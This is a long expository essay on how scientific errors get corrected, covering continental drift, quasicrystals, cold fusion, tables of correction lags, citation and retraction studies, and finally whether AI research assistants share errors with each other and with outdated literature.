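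This check was independent because it did not rely on fossils, coastlines or anyone's judgment about similar rocks. The prediction could also easily have failed, because the stripes might not have been there. The US Navy had already paid for large surveys of the sea floor for military reasons, and American and British scientists had used the data to confirm the prediction by 1966.

Earthquakes provided another test. The ocean ridges are made up of segments that are out of line with one another, with faults between them. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson pointed out that if the sea floor spreads away from both segments, the two sides of the fault between them must slide in the opposite direction to the one expected if the fault had torn a continuous ridge apart. Two years later the American seismologist Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to show that the faults moved as Wilson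 had predicted. Many of the records came from a network of seismometers that the US government had set up to detect nuclear tests.

In 1967 and 1968, Daniel McKenzie, Robert Parker and Jason Morgan showed that the movements of the crust could be described as the rotation of rigid plates on a sphere. In the resulting theory, plate tectonics, the continents ride on larger plates, whereas Wegener had imagined them pushing through the sea floor. Geologists accepted the theory very quickly. They took about 55 years to change their minds counting from Wegener's proposal in 1912, or about ten counting from the magnetic work of the late 1950s, if that was the first strong evidence.

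### A pattern that crystals were not supposed to have

Crystallographers had a much stronger reason to reject Shechtman's discovery than geologists had to reject Wegener's, because they could prove that a repeating pattern cannot have fivefold symmetry. A pattern has fivefold symmetry around a point if it looks the same after a fifth of a turn, or 72 degrees. If the pattern repeats, it must have many such points. Take two of them, A and B, that are as close together as any two can be, and call the distance between them a. Turning the pattern 72 degrees around A moves B to another such point. Turning it 72 degrees the other way around B moves A to a fourth one, on the same side of the line. The distance between the two new points is

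a × (1 − 2 cos 72°) = 0.38a

This contradicts the assumption that no two such points are closer than a. With quarter turns the two new points are a apart, and with one-sixth turns they coincide, so fourfold and sixfold symmetry are possible.

The proof is correct, but it covers only patterns that repeat. Crystallographers also assumed that any solid orderly enough to scatter X-rays or electrons into sharp spots must repeat. Shechtman (2013), in *Quasi-Periodic Crystals*, writes that researchers studied hundreds of thousands of crystals between 1912 and 1982 and found no exceptions. But Cahn (2001), in *Quasicrystals*, notes that the usual method of working out a crystal's structure assumes that it repeats. Many of those studies were therefore poor checks on the assumption.

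Steurer (2018) reports in *Quasicrystals* that metallurgists had made quasicrystals as early as 1956 without knowing it. They mostly X-rayed powdered samples, which blend the signals of many tiny grains and hide their symmetry. At least one researcher saw the forbidden pattern in an electron microscope before Shechtman did. According to Shechtman, the researcher later told his former professor that he had kept quiet because he would have had to stay two more years to study it.

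Shechtman studied rapidly cooled alloys of aluminum and manganese while visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. On April 8, 1982, he sent a beam of electrons through one of them and saw sharp spots in a ring of ten, the pattern that fivefold symmetry produces in this kind of image. NIST's *The Nobel Moment* reproduces his notebook entry, "(10 fold ???)."

The obvious explanation was twinning, in which several ordinary crystals grow together at angles and their combined spots imitate a forbidden symmetry. Shechtman spent the afternoon looking for twins. Different spots would have come from different crystals, but he traced every spot to the same grain. He then narrowed the beam to 20 nanometers, too narrow to cover several twins, and still got the whole pattern, according to Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011).

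One colleague brought Shechtman a textbook with the proof that the pattern was impossible, and his group leader called him a disgrace and told him to leave the group. John Cahn, the eminent researcher who had invited him to the bureau, first told him to go away because these were just twinned crystals, but soon became his most important supporter. Shechtman recalls in Technion's *The Quasicrystal Caucus* that he feared for his career because scientists still remembered the scandal over polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be contaminated.

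The *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected Shechtman's first paper as unlikely to interest physicists. Cahn and the French crystallographer Denis Gratias helped him and his colleague Ilan Blech write a shorter one, which *Physical Review Letters* published in November 1984, two and a half years after the discovery. Six weeks later Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt published a theory that fitted his diffraction pattern almost perfectly, and named the materials quasicrystals. They built on work from the 1970s by the mathematician Roger Penrose, who had found two tiles that can cover a plane in a pattern that never repeats. In 1982 the crystallographer Alan Mackay had shown that points arranged like the corners of such a tiling scatter light into sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. The crystallographers' assumption therefore already had a counterexample when Shechtman's paper appeared.

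### Pauling's twins

Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, was the best-known opponent. In 1985 he proposed that the alloy consisted of twinned cubic crystals with an unusually large unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats. His unit cell contained 1,168 atoms, and he wrote that the chance it was wrong was only one in 10,000. Cahn objects that Pauling fitted this structure to measurements of powdered samples and ignored the published pattern from a single grain. That pattern had none of the rows of evenly spaced spots that twins would have produced.

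Pauling replaced the block with one of 820 atoms in 1987. In *Analysis of pulsed-neutron powder diffraction patterns of the icosahedral quasicrystals*, Pauling (1991) needed about 12,100 atoms for a different alloy. A large enough block can imitate a quasicrystal to any precision, so no single measurement could rule out every version of his idea. But better measurements could make it less and less plausible.

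Other crystallographers had better reasons for doubt in 1984. Shechtman's grains were about a thousandth of a millimeter across, too small to study with X-rays, which most crystallographers trusted more than electrons. The fast cooling had also left flaws that blurred the diffraction spots. A glass made of clusters that all face the same way could have produced a similar pattern, and Shechtman and Blech had proposed such a model themselves.

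In 1987 An-Pang Tsai and his colleagues in Japan discovered an alloy of aluminum, copper and iron that formed quasicrystals even when it cooled slowly. Researchers could now grow large, nearly perfect grains and study them with X-rays. The spots were so sharp that a repeating block would have needed hundreds of thousands of atoms to produce them, and the glass model could not explain them either. Elswijk, Bronsveld and De Hosson (1988), in *Field-ion-microscopy contradiction of the quasicrystal model based on twinning*, also rejected the cubic-twin explanation, using a microscope that can show single atoms. According to *The Equivalence Between Unit-Cell Twinning and Tiling in Icosahedral Quasicrystals*, nobody has detected the boundaries that twins should have.

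Shechtman showed the first X-ray results to the International Union of Crystallography in 1987. The union set up a committee and in 1992 redefined a crystal as "any solid having an essentially discrete diffraction diagram," meaning one that produces sharp spots, whether or not its atoms form a repeating pattern. Pauling never accepted quasicrystals, but most crystallographers changed their minds before his death in 1994, contrary to Planck's claim that new scientific ideas win because their opponents die and a new generation replaces them. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

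### Why one delay was ten times as long

Quasicrystals were much easier to check than continental drift. Shechtman had described his method in detail so that others could repeat it, and within days of publication researchers began calling to say they had seen the same pattern. Steinhardt reports in *'Quasicrystal' Investigation Is Mounting* that they had found more than 100 other alloys with this symmetry by late 1988. Wegener had no experiment for others to repeat. The decisive tests of his theory needed ships, sensitive magnetic instruments, dated lavas and a worldwide earthquake network, which no group of geologists could have paid for in the 1930s. Governments eventually paid for much of this for other reasons, just as they had paid for the military radar that exposed the error in the accepted speed of light.

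Both discoveries also had to wait for people using new instruments that most experts in the field did not use. *Electron Diffraction Using Transmission Electron Microscopy* explains that the small grains in rapidly cooled alloys are very hard to study with X-rays but well suited to electron microscopes. Crystallographers could at least demand X-ray results, which they got three years later, but most geologists in the 1950s could not judge the magnetic evidence for themselves. Milsom, a critic of Oreskes, adds that very few geologists then studied the oceans, where the clearest evidence was.

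Correction also depended on who could safely disagree with leading experts. Cahn's reputation was strong enough to make people take Shechtman's paper seriously. Cahn thought any crystallographer could become famous by either disproving the discovery or extending it. Many in other countries took up the subject, but he writes that US crystallographers avoided it, largely because of Pauling. Physicists and materials scientists did not need the crystallographers' approval, so Pauling could not stop the work. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, the geologist Vladimir Beloussov opposed plate tectonics and, according to Milsom, tolerated no dissent.

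Some surprising results are accepted quickly. In 1986 two researchers at IBM found materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unexpectedly high temperatures, and they won a Nobel Prize the following year. Shechtman contrasts their reception with his own. Their result was probably accepted faster because most physicists had merely not expected it, while crystallographers thought they had a proof that his was impossible. Two main cases are too few to show how much each of these causes contributed to the delay.

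### Cold fusion and the price of accepting claims faster

People remember Wegener and Shechtman because they were right, but most surprising results are mistakes. These cases alone therefore don't show that experts should be quicker to accept surprising claims. Even Shechtman, who urges young scientists to hold on to an unexpected discovery, tells them that it will usually turn out to be an artifact, a false effect produced by the method.

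In March 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two chemists at the University of Utah, announced at a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple apparatus. Physicists believed that fusion, which powers the sun, requires enormous heat. If the chemists had been right, the world would have had a cheap new source of energy. Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the effect and failed, and most physicists soon dismissed the claim.

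In 2015 Google began a $10 million program to test cold fusion again, according to ITER's *Cold fusion*. The team included about 30 researchers, according to the University of British Columbia's *Scientists revisit the cold case of cold fusion* (2019). *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) reports that their experiments found no evidence of the effect. The team still argued that the early dismissal may have been premature, according to Physics World's *'Cold case' of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019). But thirty years of failure make it very likely that the physicists who dismissed cold fusion were right.

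In 1989 the supporters of cold fusion could have compared themselves to Shechtman. They too had reported an observation that contradicted the textbooks, and eminent critics had ridiculed it. The most useful difference was that other laboratories quickly reproduced Shechtman's pattern but could not reliably reproduce the heat from cold fusion. Replication would not have helped anyone judge Wegener's claim, which was about events that happened only once.

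If few startling claims are true, a lower standard of evidence would let in many more false claims than true ones. Suppose that 5 of every 100 are true. Under a strict standard, experts accept 60 percent of the true claims and 2 percent of the false ones, or 3 true claims and about 2 false ones. Under a looser standard, they accept 90 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, or between 4 and 5 true claims and 19 false ones. These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, experts would accept one or two true claims sooner and about 17 more false ones. A true claim that they reject at first can still be accepted later, as continental drift and quasicrystals were. The right standard also depends on what people will do with the claim. The delay in accepting continental drift held back geology but did not lead to deaths, as the delay over infants' sleeping positions did.

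Testing a claim costs much less than acting on it as if it were true, so even an unlikely claim can be worth testing. If cold fusion would be worth $1 trillion, a $10 million test that could settle whether it works would be worth its cost at odds of one in 100,000. But the same arithmetic would justify testing almost any claim whose supporters promise a large enough benefit, and nobody can pay for all those tests. It works better for claims like quasicrystals, where another laboratory can check in a few days whether the reported result is real.

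## How long correction has taken

Many widely accepted errors have lasted for decades, though most physicists gave up on cold fusion soon after it was announced in 1989. The table below divides each delay into a detection lag (until strong contrary evidence appeared), an acceptance lag (until experts or official guidance changed) and a practice lag (until people changed what they did). The second column lists when the error became widely accepted, when the evidence appeared and when the consensus changed.

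The table includes ego depletion, a disputed theory of self-control that psychologists proposed in 1998. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), a large preregistered test by many laboratories found little support for it in 2016.

| Error | Dates used | Detection lag (years) | Acceptance lag (years) | Practice lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans have 48 chromosomes | 1923 count; 1956 recount; no exact date | 33 | – | – |
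| Speed of light too low | 1935 result; 1947 measurement; 1957 official value | 12 | 10 | Below 0 |
| Drugs for extra heartbeats | 1986 first drug on sale; 1989 CAST trial; 1989 warnings | 3 | Under 1 | Short |
| Hormones to prevent heart disease | About 1990; 2002 trial; 2003 FDA warning | 12 | 1 | About 1 to halve use |
| Infants sleeping on their fronts (Britain) | 1956 Spock's manual; 1970 second study; 1991 campaign | 14 | 21 | Short |
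| Keeping peanuts from infants | 2000 advice; 2015 LEAP trial; 2017 guidelines | 15 | 2 | Over 5 |
| Limiting total fat | 1977 US dietary goals; 2006 trial; 2015 guidelines | 29 | 9 | – |
| Bloodletting for pneumonia | Before 1800; 1860s Edinburgh figures; after 1942 | Centuries | Over 70 | – |
| Radical mastectomy | 1892; 1961 matched statistics; after 1968 | 69 | Over 7 | – |
| Candidate genes for depression | Early 2000s; 2019 large test; no clear date | About 17 | – | – |
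| Ego depletion | 1998; 2016 test; still disputed in 2025 | 18 | Over 9 | – |
| Continents do not move | 1912 Wegener's proposal; late 1950s magnetic work; 1967–68 | About 45 | About 10 | – |
| All crystals repeat | 1912; 1984 paper; about 1989 | 72 | About 5 | – |

A dash means the lag does not apply or nobody can date it well. Eight rows have complete figures for both the detection lag and the acceptance lag. The detection lag was longer in seven of them, with a median of about 15 years, compared with 7 for the acceptance lag. In these cases, experts usually took longer to get a good test than to accept its result.

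Part of this difference comes from hindsight. Counting as "strong" whatever evidence finally persuaded people makes the detection lag longer and the acceptance lag shorter. For example, *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 already linked flecainide, one of the heartbeat drugs, to dangerous rhythms, especially in people with heart disease. Those data existed before the drug went on sale, so if they were strong enough, the detection lag was zero.

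### Different dates for hormone therapy

The table dates the evidence against hormone therapy to 2002, but a 1998 trial had already found that hormones did not protect women with heart disease. Counting from 1998 shortens the detection lag from 12 years to 8 and lengthens the acceptance lag from 1 year to 5.

Women's use of hormones suggests that the second trial mattered more. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* tracked the use of combined hormones in Marin County, California. Use was steady from 1995 to 1998, then fell by 14 percent between 1998 and 2001 and by 57 percent between 2002 and 2006–07.

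The practice lag depends even more on the choice of end date. The *Brazilian Guideline on Menopausal Cardiovascular Health* reports that hormone therapy use in the United States fell from 25 percent of women to 11.9 percent by 2003–04. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women* (Yang and Toriola, 2024) reports 26.9 percent in 1999 and 4.7 percent in 2020, while the Brazilian guideline gives 4.7 percent for 2012. The practice lag is about one year if it ends when use has halved, and 9 or 17 years, depending on the source, if it ends when use reaches 4.7 percent.

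Neither endpoint is clearly right, because many women take hormones to relieve symptoms, and hormones do that well. Some of the decline may have been an overreaction. In Sweden, use among women aged 50 to 54 fell by more than 80 percent from 2000 to 2010 but began to rise in 2018, according to Sundell, Brynhildsen and colleagues, in *Trends in the incidence and prevalence of menopausal hormone therapy in Sweden*.

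### Textbooks that trailed the trials

A fairer way to measure lags is to apply one rule to many documents. In 1992 Elliott Antman, Thomas Chalmers and colleagues did this for heart attack treatments. They pooled the randomized trials of each treatment in order of publication, updating the result with each new trial, to find when the evidence had become convincing. They then checked what textbook chapters and review articles had recommended over about 30 years.

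The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* reports that it took 13 years for more than half of the experts to recommend clot-dissolving drugs after pooled trial results could have shown that they worked. For antiplatelet drugs, which make blood less likely to clot, the delay was 10 years. Some experts also kept recommending treatments that did not reduce deaths or might have been harmful.

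These delays slightly overstate how slow the experts were, because nobody had pooled the trials when the evidence first became convincing. The first meta-analysis of antiplatelet drugs was published four years later, and the delay after that was six years. The 1987 *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still described the benefits of clot-dissolving drugs as unproven, five years after a systematic review had shown them. Both examples are of good treatments that experts were slow to adopt, and experts may take more or less time to drop bad ones.

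### Citations after a refutation

*Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis, 2007) examined how scientists treat a claim after trials have contradicted it. In 1993 two observational studies linked vitamin E supplements to roughly 40 percent fewer cardiovascular events, but in 2000 a large randomized trial called HOPE found no benefit. Tatsioni and colleagues sampled articles that cited the 1993 studies, and two people independently judged whether each article favored vitamin E. The favorable share fell from 77 percent in 1997 to 57 percent in 2001 and was still 50 percent in 2005, while the unfavorable share rose from 2 to 34 percent.

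The 50 percent share of favorable citations understates the refutation's effect. By 2006, citations of the two studies had fallen to 20 percent of their peak, compared with 55 percent of the 1997 level for other articles published in the same journal in 1993. Favorable citations were half of those that remained, or 10 percent of the peak total, and had fallen by almost seven-eighths from their 1997 level. Guidelines had also stopped short of recommending vitamin E. Most of the researchers who had lost interest in the claim stopped citing it, so its defenders made up much of the group still citing it.

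The defenders wrote mainly in specialist journals. The odds that an article favored vitamin E were about 12 times lower in general medical journals. Tatsioni and colleagues found a similar pattern for two other claims. In 2006, two years after a trial contradicted a study linking estrogen to less dementia, 29 of 47 articles citing the study were still favorable. Many offered reasons to discount the trial, such as the women's age or the type of estrogen. About a decade after trials contradicted the claim that beta-carotene prevents cancer, 10 of 16 citing articles were still favorable, and none of those 10 cited the leading trial against it. The sample is small, but specialists may argue with a refutation at first and later forget it.

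Failed replications have had a smaller effect on citations. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers and estimated an average decline of 14 percent, which grew over time. *Pandora's Box* describes another study in which papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated, both before and after the replications. Both results can hold because a heavily cited paper can lose 14 percent of its citations and still have more than papers that replicated. Criticism without new data may affect citations even less. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) compared papers that had received a published critical letter with similar papers that had not, and found little or no difference in citations over the next three years.

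Retraction, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a much larger effect. *Self-correction in science* found that retraction cut citations to less than half in the following years, though retracted papers were still cited about twice a year. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, found a larger relative drop for highly cited papers, whose retractions also attract more attention online.

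### How long retraction takes

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analyzed 46,087 retractions. The median time from publication to retraction ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society that retracts mostly conference papers, to 1,568 days (4.3 years) at PLoS, an open-access publisher. Times also varied widely within rheumatology, where the median was 18 months but 18 percent of the papers took more than five years to be retracted (*Retractions in Rheumatology*).

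It isn't clear whether journals correct honest mistakes faster than misconduct. In rheumatology, papers with data errors took a median of 13 months to correct, and those involving misconduct took 18. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* found the opposite, an average of 2.3 years for honest errors and 1.4 for misconduct, but mass retractions of recent papers in 2023 account for much of that difference.

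Retraction times are a poor guide to how long shared errors take to correct. Publishers usually retract papers for problems specific to one paper or a batch of them, such as plagiarism, unreliable data or rigged peer review. They normally don't retract a paper written in good faith that relies on a mistaken assumption shared across its field, even after researchers have rejected that assumption.

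### How doctors abandon discredited practices

*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* found 39 studies that measured whether doctors had cut back on a practice after evidence turned against it. Use fell in all 13 studies where people actively tried to reduce it, and in 23 of the 26 where nobody did. It fell in 25 of 27 studies of harmful practices and in 9 of 11 studies of merely ineffective ones.

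These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Seven of the 13 studies with active steps followed the withdrawal of a single painkiller, rofecoxib, which doctors could no longer prescribe once it was off the market. Another seven of the 39 studies were about hormone therapy. The review recorded whether use fell, but not how long the fall took.

Milder measures sometimes failed. The FDA's strongest type of warning had no effect on prescriptions of cisapride, a stomach drug. Use of the diet drug fenfluramine did not change after reports of harm, and fell only when the drug left the market. But intensive care doctors began to use one type of heart catheter less after a large observational study, before results from any randomized trial were available.

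### Why there is no simple average

The table contains only errors that somebody discovered, so the average of its lags would not show how long scientific errors usually last. Many claims never get a serious test. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found a suitable replication for only 24 of 89 prominent studies. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* looked through the papers citing 259 ordinary studies and found attempts to replicate only eight of them.

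Even known errors cause a problem if nobody has corrected them yet. Suppose that ten errors become accepted in the same year and a historian looks at them 20 years later. Scientists have corrected five of them, after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years, and the other five survive. The average for the corrected errors is 6 years. But the others have already lasted 20 years each, so the average for all ten must be at least

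(2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 5 × 20) / 10 = 13 years

Only a minimum is known for each of the five unfinished lags, which statisticians call censored. If the chance of correction is the same every year, the best estimate of the average lag is the total time observed divided by the number of corrections, or 130/5 = 26 years. Leaving out the uncorrected errors would make correction look more than four times as fast. The acceptance lags for bloodletting, radical mastectomy and ego depletion in the table are also minimums.

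In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) followed 762 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers that had no warning in the article's text. By October 2024, editors had removed or flagged 484 of them, and 278 remained. To include the uncorrected citations for as long as they had observed them, the researchers used survival analysis. They estimated a median time to correction of 1,344 days, or 3.7 years. The median was 228 days in the physical sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. Editors were slower to correct citations of papers that other scientists had cited often, and faster once an automated program had flagged a citation.

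This method worked because a database listed the retracted papers, so researchers could count the uncorrected citations. No such list exists for errors that scientists still believe.

A study that stops too early can also underestimate the time to retraction. *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025) reports an average of 2.5 years for 15,461 papers published from 2012 to 2021 and retracted by 2024. A paper from 2021 was counted only if its journal retracted it within about three years, so the true average is probably longer.

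The record is also biased in the opposite direction, because historians write about errors that lasted for decades and caused great harm, while a mistake that a colleague catches within a week may leave no trace. If the historian in the example had never heard of the errors that lasted 2 and 4 years, the average for the other three corrected errors would be 8 years instead of 6. Nobody knows how many short-lived or long-lasting errors are missing, so the typical lag could be longer or shorter than the table suggests.

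### What went with fast correction

Eleven rows of the table can be roughly compared by how long experts took to accept the correction. In four cases they accepted it within about five years: the heartbeat drugs, hormone therapy, peanuts and quasicrystals. In the other seven, acceptance took longer or was still incomplete at the last date available.

All four fast cases had a decisive test. Only the test for quasicrystals was cheap, and other laboratories could repeat it within days. A cheap test probably shortens the detection lag most, because nobody has to wait for a government to pay for ships or a large trial. Quasicrystals also had a rival explanation early, since Levine and Steinhardt published their theory six weeks after Shechtman's paper. But Wegener offered a rival explanation in 1912, and it did not bring quick acceptance.

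Each of the four cases also had a body with the authority to change the official position, such as the FDA or the International Union of Crystallography. Several slow cases had such bodies too. For example, health authorities took decades to act on infants' sleeping positions.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2015), in *IMPACT OF TRIALS ON CLINICAL PRACTICE*, suggest that doctors change quickly only when they believe a practice is very harmful or expensive. In the table, the error harmed people in three of the four fast cases and three of the seven slow ones. If harm had no effect on speed, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 35 percent of the time.

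A narrower definition gives a very different answer. In three of the four fast cases, but none of the slow ones, the first strong evidence was a randomized trial that showed harm. Chance would produce that pattern only about 2 percent of the time. But anyone who tries enough definitions can find an impressive pattern in eleven cases. The cases also differ in many other ways, including their century and field.

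Experiments can better isolate the effect of a single factor. *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* found that people's belief in a refuted result dropped sharply when they learned that its original authors had accepted the refutation. Scientists who admit their own mistakes may speed up correction, though the experiments measured individuals' beliefs and not how long a field takes to correct an error.

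## Whether AI research assistants share errors with each other and with the literature

People outside a field exposed several of the errors in the last section by running tests that did not depend on the field's assumptions. An AI research assistant is a system that searches literature, analyzes data, or writes or reviews research, with varying human supervision. It could provide such tests if its mistakes differed from those of the scientists it helps. But language models learn from much the same text as one another, and scientists wrote a good deal of it. Two assistants may therefore make the same mistake, so one is a poor check on the other. They may also repeat a mistake that is already in the literature, making it look even better supported.

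### How often models are wrong together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. In one of their datasets, 71 models had each answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models picking at random among the three wrong options would have agreed 33 percent of the time. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the models agreed 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

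Random picking is too low a baseline, because wrong options are seldom equally tempting. Suppose one wrong option attracts 75 percent of the people who get a question wrong, and the other two attract 12.5 percent each. When two people who answer independently are both wrong, they will pick the same wrong option 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59 percent, of the time. So the 60 percent figure alone doesn't show that models share more errors than people do.

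When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. They also agreed more often if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, by about 13 points in the first dataset and 5 in the second. The effect of accuracy may be partly due to the questions, since a question that a strong model gets wrong probably has one very tempting wrong answer.

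Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already judged each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. Kohli calculated that the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and estimated that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 5.8. On two similar datasets, the figures were 2.4 and 2.5 for the models and 4.8 and 4.0 for the people. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent.

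This comparison favors the people, because if most of them had made the same mistake, Kohli would have counted it as the right answer. They were also ordinary annotators, who probably share fewer errors than scientists who trained together.

Taking a vote among models often fails because they share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

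Language models sometimes all miss the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including several models released in 2026. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5 percent, which is more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. For some of the 17, the answer key may be wrong rather than the models. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least one model got each question right, but with 67 models choosing among four options, some will be right by luck. When Chen asked the same questions without the options, all the models in that test missed the same 12.7 percent.

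### Models from different developers, and more reasoning

An obvious remedy is to ask a model from another developer for a second opinion. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 models that anyone can download. They used simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Errors were less correlated between model families than within them, as they were in the two previous studies, but the difference was usually small:

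| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| True and false claims, 15 models | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Pairs of sentences, 9 models | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Mixed questions, 15 models | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions, 15 models | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Even the larger difference in the first row hardly reduced the number of shared mistakes. In pairs of models from the same family, both models accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims, compared with 8.9 percent in pairs from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

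The reason is that shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the share that both accept is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two models each get 20 percent of questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8 percent of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 percent. Halving both error rates while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2 percent. A scientist choosing a second model to check the first would often do better to pick a more accurate model than one from a different company.

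Whether two models come from different companies is also a poor guide to whether they make different mistakes. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined models from different developers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found the same when models checked one another's fact-checking. Replacing a single model with a team raised accuracy by 10 points where the team's errors overlapped least with that model's, and by 3 points where they overlapped most. The paper tested only six arrangements of models, but its results suggest measuring how much two models' errors overlap before relying on one to check the other.

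Newer models usually reason at length before they answer, which makes them right more often but also seems to make their remaining mistakes more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) asked two models each question eight times, with reasoning on and with it off, so that nothing else differed. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of math problems, the chance of a match rose from 30 to 49 percent. But the share of problems on which the models were usually wrong fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. A scientist who runs such an assistant several times will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but those that remain are more likely to be the same each time.

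Althoubi measured repeated answers from only one model, but there is a little evidence on agreement between different models. When the nine models in Kohli's panel wrote out their reasoning before answering, the average correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72 to 69 percent.

### Outdated advice and retracted papers

Medicine is a good field for testing whether models repeat old errors, because reviews and guidelines record when the accepted answer changed. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions on which Cochrane reviews had changed their verdict. The models gave the outdated verdict 32 to 41 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). In nearly half of the cases, the old verdict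 was "not enough information", which is not really a false belief.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a better test, with 721 questions about guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current advice, the old advice, two other plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5, released in 2025, chose the current advice 71 percent of the time, the old advice 15 percent, and the other two wrong answers 3 percent in total. It was therefore five times as likely to choose the old advice as the other two wrong answers combined, while Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, was only one and a half times as likely. The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them were old advice.

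Models may favor old claims because those claims appear more often in their training text. Vladika and colleagues searched the training text of an open model and found more mentions of older Cochrane reviews than of recent ones, which other writers had had less time to repeat. The models they tested often cited particular studies, including reviews more than ten years old. GPT-4o, however, mostly referred to studies without naming them, which makes an outdated source harder to spot. Scientists also rely on outdated claims, as their favorable citations of the refuted vitamin E studies show.

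In tests by Guan and colleagues, live search changed accuracy on current advice by between −3 and +6 percentage points, even though it lets an assistant look up the latest guideline. In one failure, the search tool found the right guideline but also returned other web pages, and the model still answered incorrectly.

Newer models do well when given the right document. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the text of the new guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized 98 percent of the changes, gave clinically correct advice for 92 percent, and included every important part of the change for 78 percent.

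Only a minority of the failures involved repeating old advice. Zeng and colleagues studied the failures most closely in a small model, Qwen3-4B, which kept outdated content in only 6 percent of its answers. More often it left something out, including important qualifiers, or misstated the strength of the recommendation or the group of patients. These mistakes can make a summary sound more certain or more general than its source. In a sample of answers checked by two clinicians, 144 did not fully include the revision, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

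These results compare well with the human record. Medical experts were years late in recommending clot-dissolving drugs, while an assistant given a new guideline usually adjusts its advice at once. But all of these tests begin after experts have changed their minds, so they are mainly evidence about the practice lag. They can't show whether a model would have questioned the advice to lay infants on their fronts while popular manuals still recommended it.

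Models that cannot go online often fail to recognize retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed articles that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models described 82 to 88 percent of the articles as not retracted. All three missed the same 125 articles, compared with about 98 expected if their answers had been independent. Often the only reason they gave was that the abstract did not mention a retraction, so they may have learned about some of the retractions and failed to use the information. An assistant with live search could check a paper's status directly, but Thelwall did not test one.

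### Jeannot's argument about independence

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that automated research could weaken self-correction. In this account, science catches mistakes because the people who check a result are largely independent of those who produced it, with different equipment, training and incentives. In a fully automated pipeline, AI agents built on the same models propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyze the data and check the conclusion, so every later check shares any bias the models introduced at the first step. People can replicate only a small fraction of the output, and replication by similar models would repeat the same errors. Developers later train new models on the published results, so the error becomes a starting assumption for further research.

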